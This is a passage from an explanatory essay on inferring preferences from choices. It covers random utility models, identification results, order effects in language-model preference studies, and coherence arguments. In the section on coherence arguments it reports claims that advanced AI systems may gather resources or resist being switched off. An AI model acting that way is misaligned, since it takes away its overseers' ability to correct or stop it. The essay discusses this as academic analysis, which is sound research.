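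*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) shows that the triangle condition can miss real cycles. In one example, a person answers all three pairs in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 she reverses all three choices. Every round is a cycle, but she makes each of the first three choices with a frequency of 0.66, and these frequencies sum to 1.98. Someone who alternates among three consistent rankings would have almost the same frequencies. An analyst can distinguish the two people only by looking at which answers occur together in the same round.

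Birnbaum also questioned the statistical test's assumption that a subject's repeated choices are independent. For 15 of the 18 students, answers from rounds close together were more alike than answers from rounds far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted during the experiment.

Despite these objections, Birnbaum agreed that there is very little evidence for the kind of intransitivity Tversky reported. But the question is not entirely settled. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of the gambling task and found that a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time fitted most individuals very well. Many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicted.

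### Error, changing tastes or several agents

An agent who picks coffee over tea 80 per cent of the time may always prefer coffee and sometimes make a mistake, or her tastes may change. If the data come from many people, the 80 per cent may also be the share who prefer coffee. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, notes that the same mathematics describes a single person whose preferences vary and a population whose members have different preferences.

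Asking the same question twice can help to separate these explanations:

| Source of the variation | Coffee both times | Tea both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent always prefers coffee but makes a mistake in a fifth of her choices | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| One agent wants coffee on four days out of five, and answers twice on the same day | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| The same agent answers on two separate days | 64% | 4% | 32% |
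| Eight people in ten always pick coffee, the others always pick tea, and each answers twice | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Coffee's overall share is 80 per cent in every row, so a model fitted only to the shares can't tell them apart.

Several of these sources can be present in the same data. Birnbaum reanalysed an experiment in which 327 people chose twice between the same gambles. For one pair, 221 people chose the safer gamble the first time and 212 the second time. If the two answers had been independent, about 143 people would have chosen it both times, but 181 did. People therefore differed in their tastes. But 71 people switched. A model in which each person has a fixed preference and makes a mistake 12 per cent of the time fitted all these figures well.

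Regenwetter and colleagues think error is an unsatisfying explanation when someone chooses each option about half the time, since her error rate would have to be close to 50 per cent. Birnbaum points out that people occasionally choose a gamble with lower prizes than the alternative at the same odds, and that a model with a distribution over rankings but no errors can explain this only by assuming that they sometimes prefer less money.

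Pooled data can make ordinary differences in taste look like a failure of the utility model. Si gives an example from an experiment on snacks. The subjects chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84 per cent, so the Bradley–Terry model can't fit. But the figures are exactly what we would see from four groups of people who never waver:

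| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these pooled figures would give M&M's and fruit snacks almost the same utility, even though nobody in these four groups is close to indifferent between them.

Some choices may also vary because the options are hard to compare. Shubatt and Yang found that people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the problems with the most difficult tradeoffs than on those with the easiest. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate term for difficulty, so if choices split 55 to 45, the fitted utilities of the two options will be almost equal. The agent may value one much more highly but have trouble working out which.

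## What choice probabilities leave undetermined

Recording more choices would not remove this ambiguity, because both explanations predict the same 55 to 45 split. A feature of a model is identified if it has the same value in every version of the model that fits the data equally well. *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) applies this idea to whole models, defining a random utility model as identified if no two of its distributions over rankings give the same choice probabilities on every menu.

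A model can fit badly and still be identified. The Bradley–Terry model fitted the earlier majority cycle poorly, but equal weights were the only best ones. A model can also fit perfectly without being identified. For example, the distribution over rankings that reproduced the earlier record of 90 choices among coffee, tea and juice isn't the only one that does:

| Ranking, best to worst | Earlier distribution | Alternative |
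|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, juice | 10/30 | 6/30 |
| Coffee, juice, tea | 8/30 | 10/30 |
| Tea, coffee, juice | 8/30 | 10/30 |
| Tea, juice, coffee | 0 | 2/30 |
| Juice, coffee, tea | 0 | 2/30 |
| Juice, tea, coffee | 4/30 | 0 |

The two distributions give the same choice probabilities for every pair of drinks but not for the menu of all three. From that menu, the agent would pick tea 8 times in 30 under the earlier distribution and 12 times in 30 under the alternative, so an analyst who also sees those choices can tell the distributions apart. Turansick (2021) notes in *Identification in the Random Utility Model* that only one distribution can fit the choice probabilities from every menu when there are three or fewer options. With four options, more than one distribution may fit them.

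### Two towns with the same choices

Peter Fishburn published the standard example in 1998. Here it is with drinks and two imaginary towns:

| Town | Half of the residents | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Coffee, tea, juice, water | Tea, coffee, water, juice |
| Barton | Coffee, tea, water, juice | Tea, coffee, juice, water |

In both towns, everyone ranks coffee and tea above juice and water. If a menu has both hot drinks, half the residents take coffee and half take tea. If it has only one hot drink, everyone takes that drink. If it has only juice and water, the residents split evenly between them. The two towns therefore have the same choice probabilities on every menu, although no ranking occurs in both.

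The towns differ in which tastes go together. In Ashby, everyone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers juice to water, while in Barton everyone who prefers coffee to tea prefers water to juice. If a café sold only two set meals, coffee with juice and tea with water, every resident of Ashby could get both of her favourites, but no resident of Barton could.

Choice probabilities don't show which answers came from the same resident. An analyst could distinguish the towns by asking each resident both questions, coffee or tea and juice or water, and keeping each resident's two answers together.

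Caradonna and Turansick prove that all failures of this kind come from exchanging parts of rankings. When two rankings have the same options in their top group but order both that group and the remaining options differently, exchanging their lower parts changes no choice probability. One such exchange turns Ashby's distribution of rankings into Barton's, and a partial exchange gives a town where all four rankings are equally common. They show that a series of these exchanges connects any two distributions with the same choice probabilities.

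### When only one distribution fits

Turansick gives two conditions for uniqueness. One applies to a distribution that the analyst has already found to fit the choice probabilities. That distribution is unique if and only if it contains no two rankings that share the same top group but differ in order both within that group and below it.

The other condition uses the choice data directly. Each ranking traces a route that starts at the full menu and removes the best remaining option at each step. The Block–Marschak polynomials give the share of traffic on each leg. In both towns, half of the traffic reaches the menu of juice and water from a menu that also had coffee, and half from a menu that also had tea. Half then leaves by removing juice and half by removing water. These shares don't show how the traffic from each earlier menu divides between the two removals. More than one distribution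 of rankings fits the data if and only if two routes in use meet after coming from different menus and later separate.

When several distributions fit, they don't all contain the same rankings, so the analyst can't tell which types of people exist. Turansick also shows that this ambiguity always appears in some set of four options, so checking the options four at a time is enough to detect it.

The Bradley–Terry model gives every ranking a positive probability, so with four or more options, some other distribution over rankings always produces the same choice probabilities. *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, by Chambers and Turansick, points out that the model's weights are still identified once the analyst fixes their total. The data therefore select one set of weights if we assume the Bradley–Terry model, but they can't show that the agent's rankings follow it.

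An analyst can also restore uniqueness by ruling out some rankings in advance, but with many options she has to rule out nearly all of them. Chambers and Turansick prove that such a model can be identified only if it allows at most (n − 2) × 2^(n − 1) + 2 rankings of n options. The limit is 18 of the 24 rankings of four options, 50 of the 120 rankings of five, and 1,794 of the 362,880 rankings of nine.

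The answer may then come from the restriction. A common restriction assumes that the options lie on a known scale and that people differ only in how far they lean towards one end, so that someone who leans further does so on every pair. With the same choice data, this restriction selects Ashby's distribution if the analyst orders the scale as coffee, tea, juice, water, and Barton's if she orders it as coffee, tea, water, juice.

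### Choices among gambles

Gambles can reveal which tastes go together if the agent values them by expected utility. Suppose every resident gives her four drinks utilities of 4, 3, 1 and 0, from best to worst. The analyst offers each resident a choice between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of coffee or juice. The second gives a 30 per cent chance each of coffee and tea and a 20 per cent chance each of juice and water. For every resident, the utilities of coffee and tea add up to 7 and those of juice and water to 1, so the second gamble is worth 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3. In Ashby, the first gamble is worth 2.5 to half of the residents and 1.5 to the rest, so half of them take it. In Barton, nobody takes the first gamble because it is worth 2 to everyone.

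The analyst doesn't need to know the utilities beforehand. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) showed in *Random Expected Utility* that if every preference in the distribution follows expected utility, only one distribution fits the choice probabilities from all menus of gambles. Lin gives a short proof for money prizes, setting the utility of the worst prize to 0 and that of the best to 1. The probability that the agent prefers a gamble to a slightly altered version of it then gives the probability that a weighted sum of the other prizes' utilities falls below a threshold. By varying the alteration, the analyst learns the distribution of every such weighted sum. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, these distributions together determine the joint distribution of the utilities.

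In 2026 Lin examined how far this result extends to people who don't follow expected utility. It holds for disappointment aversion, which adds one parameter for how much a person minds an outcome worse than the gamble's overall value. It fails for betweenness preferences, a broader class in which someone indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Lin's counterexample resembles Fishburn's, with two people exchanging their preferences among the less attractive gambles.

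Under weighted expected utility, which gives each prize a weight as well as a utility, choice probabilities determine a unique distribution over preferences when there are three prizes, but not when there are four or more. The number of parameters doesn't explain when the distribution is unique. Lin notes that it is unique under another theory whose preferences need infinitely many parameters.

The choices also cannot confirm that expected utility was the right assumption. In *Random Non-Expected Utility*, Lin (2020) constructs a population whose choice probabilities fit random expected utility even though none of its members maximizes expected utility.

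All these theorems assume that the analyst knows the exact choice probabilities for every menu. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that utilities fitted to larger and larger finite sets of choices can fail to approach the agent's own, even when she has one fixed preference and the theory allows only one utility for it. It also proves that for many standard theories this problem disappears if the options are sums of money that depend on chance and the agent always prefers more.

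### What a frequency of one half can mean

Even a single choice frequency can have several explanations. Suppose an agent picks coffee over tea half the time, and the analyst lists coffee first in half of the trials:

| Source of the answers | Coffee's share when listed first | Coffee's share when listed second | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is indifferent and tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
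| She strongly prefers coffee half the time and tea half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| She always picks whichever drink comes first | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| She never gives a readable answer, and the analyst counts half a vote for each drink | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Analysts of language models commonly pool answers over both orders of listing the options. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) queries each of the 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times, and pools the answers over repetitions and both orders before fitting a Thurstonian model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also uses both orders, and counts each unreadable answer as half a vote for each option. Balancing the order keeps a habit of picking the first-listed option from favouring either option, but it also makes the habit look like indifference unless the analyst compares the two orders.

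A small bonus can distinguish an indifferent agent from one with strong but changing tastes, which comparing the orders can't do. If the analyst offers five cents with the coffee, an indifferent agent who likes money will choose the coffee every time, while an agent whose strong preference switches between the two drinks will still choose each about half the time.

In the *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (2006), Gul and Pesendorfer prove that an agent who breaks ties at random has the same choice probabilities as some agent who almost never has ties. In their example, the second agent's utilities are arbitrarily close to a tie. Both agents would respond to the five-cent bonus in the same way, so it can't distinguish between them, but it does rule out strongly opposed tastes.

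### Estimating an order effect

A habit of picking the first-listed option can also be partial. Suppose an agent picks coffee over tea 90 per cent of the time when coffee comes first and 60 per cent of the time when it comes second. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a method for correcting language models that grade pairs of answers, add an order term b to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of x over y = u(x) − u(y) + b if x comes first, and u(x) − u(y) − b if x comes second.

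A share of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1, so the log-odds are ln(9) = 2.20. A share of 60 per cent means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the log-odds are ln(1.5) = 0.41. The utility gap is the average of the two log-odds, 1.30, and b is half their difference, 0.90. Without the order effect, the model predicts the agent would choose coffee 79 per cent of the time, whereas the average of the two observed shares is 75 per cent.

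Averaging the orders can also worsen the fit of an otherwise correct model. Suppose b is 2 and the utility gaps from coffee to tea and from tea to juice are both 1. Averaged over both orders, the agent then chooses coffee over tea 61 per cent of the time, tea over juice 61 per cent, and coffee over juice 74 per cent. No Bradley–Terry model without an order term fits these figures, since the first two would imply 71 per cent for coffee over juice. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate the order effect before they compare utilities.

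They prove that the choice probabilities determine the utilities and b, apart from the arbitrary zero point, if the comparisons meet two conditions. The comparisons must connect all the options, directly or through a chain, and must contain at least one loop around which the order effects don't cancel. Showing one pair in both orders creates such a loop.

A loop can also meet the condition when each pair appears in only one order. Suppose coffee always appears before tea, tea before juice, and coffee before juice. If we add the log-odds of choosing coffee over tea to those of choosing tea over juice, then subtract those of choosing coffee over juice, the utilities cancel and exactly b remains.

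The condition fails if the analyst compares only hot drinks with cold ones and always lists the hot drink first. Adding 1 to the utility of every hot drink and subtracting 1 from b then leaves every prediction unchanged. A strong preference for hot drinks looks the same as a strong habit of picking the first-listed option, however many answers the analyst collects.

The method also assumes that b is the same for every pair, and it can't recover preferences from an agent who always picks the first-listed option. For such an agent, the fit keeps improving as b grows, and with a large enough b almost any utilities reproduce the answers.

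### What the Thurstonian numbers mean

The zero point and unit of a Thurstonian scale are arbitrary. The earlier fit gave coffee, tea and juice mean utilities of 0.79, 0 and −0.79, with standard deviations of 1, 2.9 and 1. If we multiply all six numbers by 10 and then add 100 to each mean, the means become 107.9, 100 and 92.1, and every predicted probability stays the same. Juice's negative utility in the original fit therefore doesn't imply that the agent dislikes juice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* sets the average utility to zero in each fit, which is also an arbitrary choice of zero point.

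Ratios of gaps survive such changes of scale, but they depend on the assumed noise. The earlier fit made the gap from coffee to tea equal to the gap from tea to juice, because it gave coffee and juice the same standard deviation. The same three choice frequencies also fit perfectly under other assumptions:

| Assumed standard deviation of juice (coffee's is 1) | Standard deviation of tea | Gap from coffee to tea | Gap from tea to juice |
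|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.20 | 1.28 |

So these frequencies don't determine which gap is larger. But in every row, coffee's mean is above tea's and tea's is above juice's, as the majority choices require.

The inferred utility gaps also depend on the assumed shape of the noise. Suppose an agent picks one option over the other 75 per cent of the time in one pair and 99.9 per cent in a second. The second utility gap is 6.3 times the first under the Bradley–Terry model, but 4.6 times the first under a Thurstonian model with equal standard deviations.

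When an agent makes nearly the same choice every time, the data show little beyond the order of the options. Suppose she picks coffee over tea in all ten trials, and the utility of each drink has a standard deviation of 1. A gap of 0.9 between the mean utilities would produce this record about 5 per cent of the time, a gap of 3 would produce it 84 per cent of the time, and a gap of 30 would almost always produce it. The fit improves as the gap grows, so no finite value is best. If all the choices are like this, the reported gaps depend on where the fitting program starts and when it stops, or on a penalty the analyst adds for large values.

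Choices between closely matched options provide more information about utility distances. *Utility Engineering* (2025) therefore starts with a random set of pairs, fits a Thurstonian model to the answers, and then adds pairs whose fitted means are close and whose options have appeared in few comparisons. Long distances are then largely sums of short ones. If ten options are ranked and each is chosen over the next 75 per cent of the time, a model that gives every option a standard deviation of 1 puts the top option 8.6 above the bottom one. A direct comparison would hardly test this figure, because the agent would pick the top option almost every time even if the distance were only 5.

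### From utilities to exchange rates

Some analysts go further and calculate how much of one good an agent would trade for another, as in the exchange rates published for language models. They fit a curve to the utilities of different amounts of each good:

U = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the amount, a is how quickly utility rises with the logarithm of the amount, and b is the utility of a single unit. (This b has nothing to do with the order term.)

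Suppose a is 0.5 for both coffee and tea, and b is 1.5 for coffee and 1 for tea. An ounce of coffee has a utility of 1.5. To find the amount of tea with the same utility, we solve 0.5 ln(M) + 1 = 1.5, which gives ln(M) = 1 and M = 2.7. The agent would therefore trade one ounce of coffee for 2.7 ounces of tea. In general, if both goods have the same a,

exchange rate = e^((b(coffee) − b(tea)) / a).

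The arbitrary zero point and unit cancel out of this formula. Errors in b don't, and the exponential magnifies them. If coffee's b were 2 instead of 1.5, the rate would be 7.4 ounces of tea, about 2.7 times as much. The magnification is greater when a is smaller, because utility then rises more slowly and it takes a larger amount of tea to make up the same difference:

| Shift in b | Factor by which the rate changes if a = 0.5 | Factor if a = 0.25 |
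|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 55 |

In a Thurstonian model with standard deviations of 1, a shift of 0.5 makes a modest change in behaviour, turning an even split between two options into 64 to 36. Random errors of this size tend to average out when many comparisons contribute to b. But an error that affects every comparison in the same way, such as wording that makes coffee sound more appealing, remains however many answers the analyst collects.

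If a differs between the goods, they have no single exchange rate. Suppose a is 0.5 for coffee and 0.4 for tea, and b is the same for both. One ounce of coffee is then worth one ounce of tea, but 1,000 ounces of coffee are worth about 5,600 ounces of tea.

Checking that larger amounts have higher utilities within a group doesn't test the rates between groups. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports an average rank correlation of 0.9998 between the number of people or animals saved and the fitted utility within each country, religion or species, but this correlation would be 1 for any positive a and any b.

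An analyst can test an exchange rate more directly by offering one ounce of coffee against varying amounts of tea and looking for the amount at which the agent chooses each option half the time. But a habit of picking the first-listed option can also produce an even split. Suppose the agent with the 2.7-ounce rate picks the first-listed option whenever the two utilities differ by less than 0.5. If each option is listed first in half the trials, she would split her choices evenly for any amount of tea between 1 and 7.4 ounces.

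## Why any behaviour can be read as pursuing some goal

An analyst who can change either of two assumptions after seeing the choices can find a goal behind any behaviour, however much choice data she collects. The first assumption is about what counts as one option, for example that coffee on Monday and coffee on Tuesday are the same thing. The second is that the agent tends to choose what it values more. Every utility function so far depended on the analyst making both assumptions before looking at any choices.

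### Describing options by their menus

Splitting coffee into two options was enough to remove the earlier cycle of coffee, tea and juice. The analyst can go further and describe every option by the drink and the menu it came from:

| Menu | Chosen option (utility 1) | Rejected option (utility 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and tea | Coffee from this menu | Tea from this menu |
| Tea and juice | Tea from this menu | Juice from this menu |
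| Juice and coffee | Juice from this menu | Coffee from this menu |

If the analyst includes the menu in each option's description, no option appears in more than one comparison. A utility function can then fit any answers about any number of drinks, even answers chosen by coin flip. If the agent later answers differently on the same menu, the analyst can add the date to the description.

The price is that the fitted function, like a list of past choices, predicts nothing about a new menu.

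Milder redescriptions also make the test easier to pass. Suppose the agent chooses from each pair of three drinks once in the morning and once in the evening, giving six answers and 64 possible patterns:

| What counts as the same option | Patterns that fit a ranking | Chance that coin flips pass |
|---|---|---|
| A drink, at any time | 6 | 9% |
| A drink at one time of day | 36 | 56% |
| A drink from one menu at one time of day | 64 | 100% |

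The analyst can't simply insist on the first row, because plenty of people want coffee in the morning and not in the evening.

### Which differences count

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent "without referring to something external to choice behavior", such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. No ranking of these options fits both choices, because adding a second apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing. Her choices are consistent with politeness, though, since she is avoiding taking the last apple.

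We could restore a ranking by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome argued that an analyst may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, which bores him. But when he can only stay at home or go mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. If it is rational to care about cowardice, staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, so Maurice's preferences do not form a cycle.

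An agent can still fail the test under Broome's rule. For example, someone has no ranking if she reverses her choice between coffee and tea whenever juice is on the menu, though nothing she could reasonably care about depends on the juice. But to judge whether an agent is consistent, the analyst must first know which differences it is rational to care about. Broome's rule therefore relies on the kind of outside judgement that Sen thought unavoidable.

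### A utility function over whole histories

The analyst can also redescribe behaviour that extends over time. A history is everything that happens from beginning to end, including everything the agent does. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible beginning of a history. For any policy, we can define

U(h) = 1 if the agent follows the policy at every step of history h, and 0 otherwise.

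For any policy, we can define a utility function U that equals 1 if the agent always follows the policy and 0 if it ever departs from it. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, the highest possible utility, so it maximizes the expected value of U.

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, discusses a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up where he started but $150 poorer. He still maximizes a utility function defined from his policy, which assigns 1 to the round trip and 0 to staying at home with the money. A stone also maximizes a function of this kind, which assigns 1 to every history in which the stone lies still until something pushes it.

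Forbidding ties excludes a function that gives every option the same utility, but it doesn't exclude the function U, which ranks the agent's actual behaviour strictly above every alternative. However, we must already know the agent's policy to write U down, so U adds nothing to a list of what the agent does.

### The dispute over coherence arguments

Utility functions over histories are central to a dispute about how advanced AI systems will behave. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would leave the agent better off in something it cares about and worse off in nothing. The argument under dispute, which Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, calls "surprisingly simple", runs roughly as follows:

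1. Unless an agent behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So they will behave as if they maximize expected utility.

Many authors then infer that these systems will pursue goals, and may gather resources or resist being switched off in order to achieve them.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) supports the first premise with examples. In one, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No single exchange rate fits her trades, because she gave four apples for each orange in the first and accepted only two apples for an orange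 in the second.

Yudkowsky points out that this is a loss only if apples have some value to Alice. If she enjoyed the trading, she may have got what she wanted. He also doesn't claim that an agent has a utility function in its head. Suppose a hospital administrator accepts every measure that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, rejects every one that costs more than $600,000, and never sees one in between. His decisions fit a price of $510,000 per life and a price of $590,000 equally well, and he may never have thought of a price.

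The AI researcher Rohin Shah argues that maximizing expected utility doesn't make a system goal-directed. As Ronny Fernandez summarizes the argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. The function U establishes the first premise, and the stone is an example of the second. Fernandez accepts the argument as technically sound, but thinks it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

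No theorem requires utility to depend only on states of the world, such as which city the traveller is in and how much money he has. Ngo notes that Yudkowsky must intend something like this restriction, since he treats circular travel as incoherent. But it would exclude some natural goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether she has succeeded, because the records may be lost or false.

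The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state. He is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip. If those differences count, he has never faced the same option twice, and his choices can't conflict. Ngo concludes that behaviour is coherent or incoherent only relative to the features that people consider important. (He later wrote that he was no longer sure his definitions were useful, but that he stood by the broad thrust.)

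If we stipulate what the agent cares about, its behaviour may no longer fit any goal. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) considers only values over the state at a final time. Suppose a traveller can reach either San Francisco or San Jose by nightfall wherever he starts. He goes to San Francisco from Berkeley, but to San Jose from Oakland. No strict ranking of final cities fits both journeys, but the journeys don't show that the final city is all he cares about.

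A better reply from defenders of the coherence argument is that training would remove strange preferences over histories. If developers reward a system for the results of its actions, it is unlikely to value expensive round trips. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues that agents with incoherent preferences face pressure to reform them. Both arguments give reasonable grounds for expecting an agent to have goals, but they depend on how the agent came about and what might change it, and its choices alone don't reveal either.

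*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes the first premise instead. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, including completeness, but their theorem does not concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

An agent with incomplete preferences may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it if she were indifferent, but may change nothing if she has a preferential gap.

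Such a gap could lose her a dollar if she swapped the egg and a dollar for the album, then swapped the album for the egg alone. Thornley argues that she can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has the album, she keeps it, which fits her preferences because she never preferred the egg alone to it. She therefore avoids the dominated strategy even though no utility function over these goods represents her preferences.

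The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objected that once she holds the album, the offer she gave up is gone and gives her no reason to refuse the egg. Thornley answered that the argument is about how advanced AI systems will behave, which may differ from what rationality requires, and that a system could well follow this policy. But he agrees with Shah that an observer who sees only an agent's decisions and knows nothing about its preferences can read any behaviour as expected-utility maximization. The woman's choices, for example, maximize some utility function over histories.

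### The same choices from opposite goals

So far we have assumed that the agent always chooses what she values most, and the analyst has adjusted only the values attributed to her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, a procedure, perfect or flawed, that turns those rewards into behaviour. An analyst who sees only the behaviour has to infer both.

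Consider an agent who picks coffee over tea, coffee over juice, and tea over juice. Each row of this table produces exactly those choices:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Reward for juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the drink with the highest reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the drink with the lowest reward | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed list of answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

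She may like coffee best, like it least and always choose badly, or want nothing at all.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This holds because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is. They call this a no-free-lunch result, meaning that no method can narrow down the rewards without assumptions about the planner.

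The result holds even if the analyst knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. All compatible pairs of planner and reward function assign the same probability to any given choice, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 for any two of them.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose a waiter must bring the agent coffee or tea, and he knows only that each is worth between −1 and 1 to her. If he brings tea when coffee is worth 1 and tea −1, she gets 2 less than she could have, which is the worst possible shortfall. Bringing coffee carries the same risk. If he tosses a coin, the expected shortfall can still be 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever an assistant does, its expected shortfall is at least half the worst possible one under some reward function.

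One pair in their proof consists of a reward function that gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action, and a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This reward function is the utility function over histories applied one step at a time. An analyst who redescribes the options treats the planner as rational and attributes all the behaviour to the goal, whereas one who keeps the fixed list attributes it to the planner.

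### Why simplicity doesn't select the true pair

The fixed list looks like a contrived explanation, and scientists usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the explanation.

If a planner and reward function are compatible with a policy, applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The contrived pairs consist of the policy plus a few short instructions, such as "ignore the reward", so they are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

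Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a short instruction. If the true pair describes an agent who likes coffee and chooses what she likes, the pair in which she dislikes coffee and consistently chooses what she dislikes is almost as simple. A preference for simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to choose between them.

The shortest description of a chess program's policy probably includes its search for good moves and its rule for what counts as a win. A planner-reward pair with zero reward can put both inside the planner. Looking for a short description may therefore reveal how the program actually works, but it doesn't show which part of the program is the goal.

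Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to specify the agent's biases in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify how much of each price was due to bias. One common way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's prior weight for every extra bit of program. A true pair only ten bits longer than a contrived one would then start with less than a thousandth of the contrived pair's weight.

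This part has no proof, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable". The other results assume an ordinary programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair of planner and reward function has the shortest program, but they would have to know the true pair to do so. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help, and neither does limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function alone.

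### What further situations can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour, usually as it moves through a series of states. Researchers have long known that rewards are ambiguous even when the planner is known, and Armstrong and Mindermann trace the point to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. This ambiguity is much milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because observing the agent in more situations removes part of it.

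Suppose a woman who plans perfectly walks through a park to a café every morning, rather than along a street to a library. We can't tell from this choice alone whether she likes the park or the café. Now suppose the council reroutes the paths so that the park leads to the library and the street to the café. She will take the street if she cares only about the café, and the park if she cares only about the park. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh for the general result that observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments resolves such ambiguities.

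Other ambiguities remain in every environment. Doubling all the rewards or adding the same amount to each leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as with any utility scale. If rewards can attach to moves between places, the analyst can also add 1 whenever the woman enters the park and subtract 1 whenever she leaves. On every map, the total for any walk that starts and ends outside the park stays the same. These changes are mostly harmless because they don't affect what the agent should do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes of this sort each kind of data fails to rule out.

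Any behaviour is also compatible with perfect planning if the reward is zero everywhere. Krishnamurthy writes the standard problem as linear inequalities, which require that no alternative action would lower the agent's expected total cost. If all the costs are zero, every inequality holds. The analyst can exclude this solution by requiring the observed behaviour to be strictly better than some alternative.

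Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite goals lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one possible hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think she will probably win, given the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his manner that he has the better hand. A few more observations would help a great deal in working out which goal she has.

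If Alice could see that Bob's hand was worse, she would call if she wanted to win money and fold if she wanted to lose it. An analyst could then tell her goal from her choice, provided she acts sensibly on what she sees. But if the analyst allows that Alice may always do the opposite of what serves her goal, a call is again compatible with either goal, and so is her play in every other hand.

### The cost of ruling out the extra readings

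If an analyst fixes the options in advance to prevent redescription, agents like Sen's polite guest may fail the consistency test only because the description omits something they care about. A failure could therefore mean that the agent is inconsistent or that the description is wrong. Distinguishing between options more finely reduces the risk of misjudging an agent, but it also makes the test easier for random choices to pass, as in the example of the morning and evening drinks.

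To rule out perverse planners, she has to assume something about the agent's errors. Random utility models already do this. We can write the Bradley–Terry model with an extra number β for how reliably the agent follows her utilities:

P(x over y) = e^(βu(x)) / (e^(βu(x)) + e^(βu(y))).

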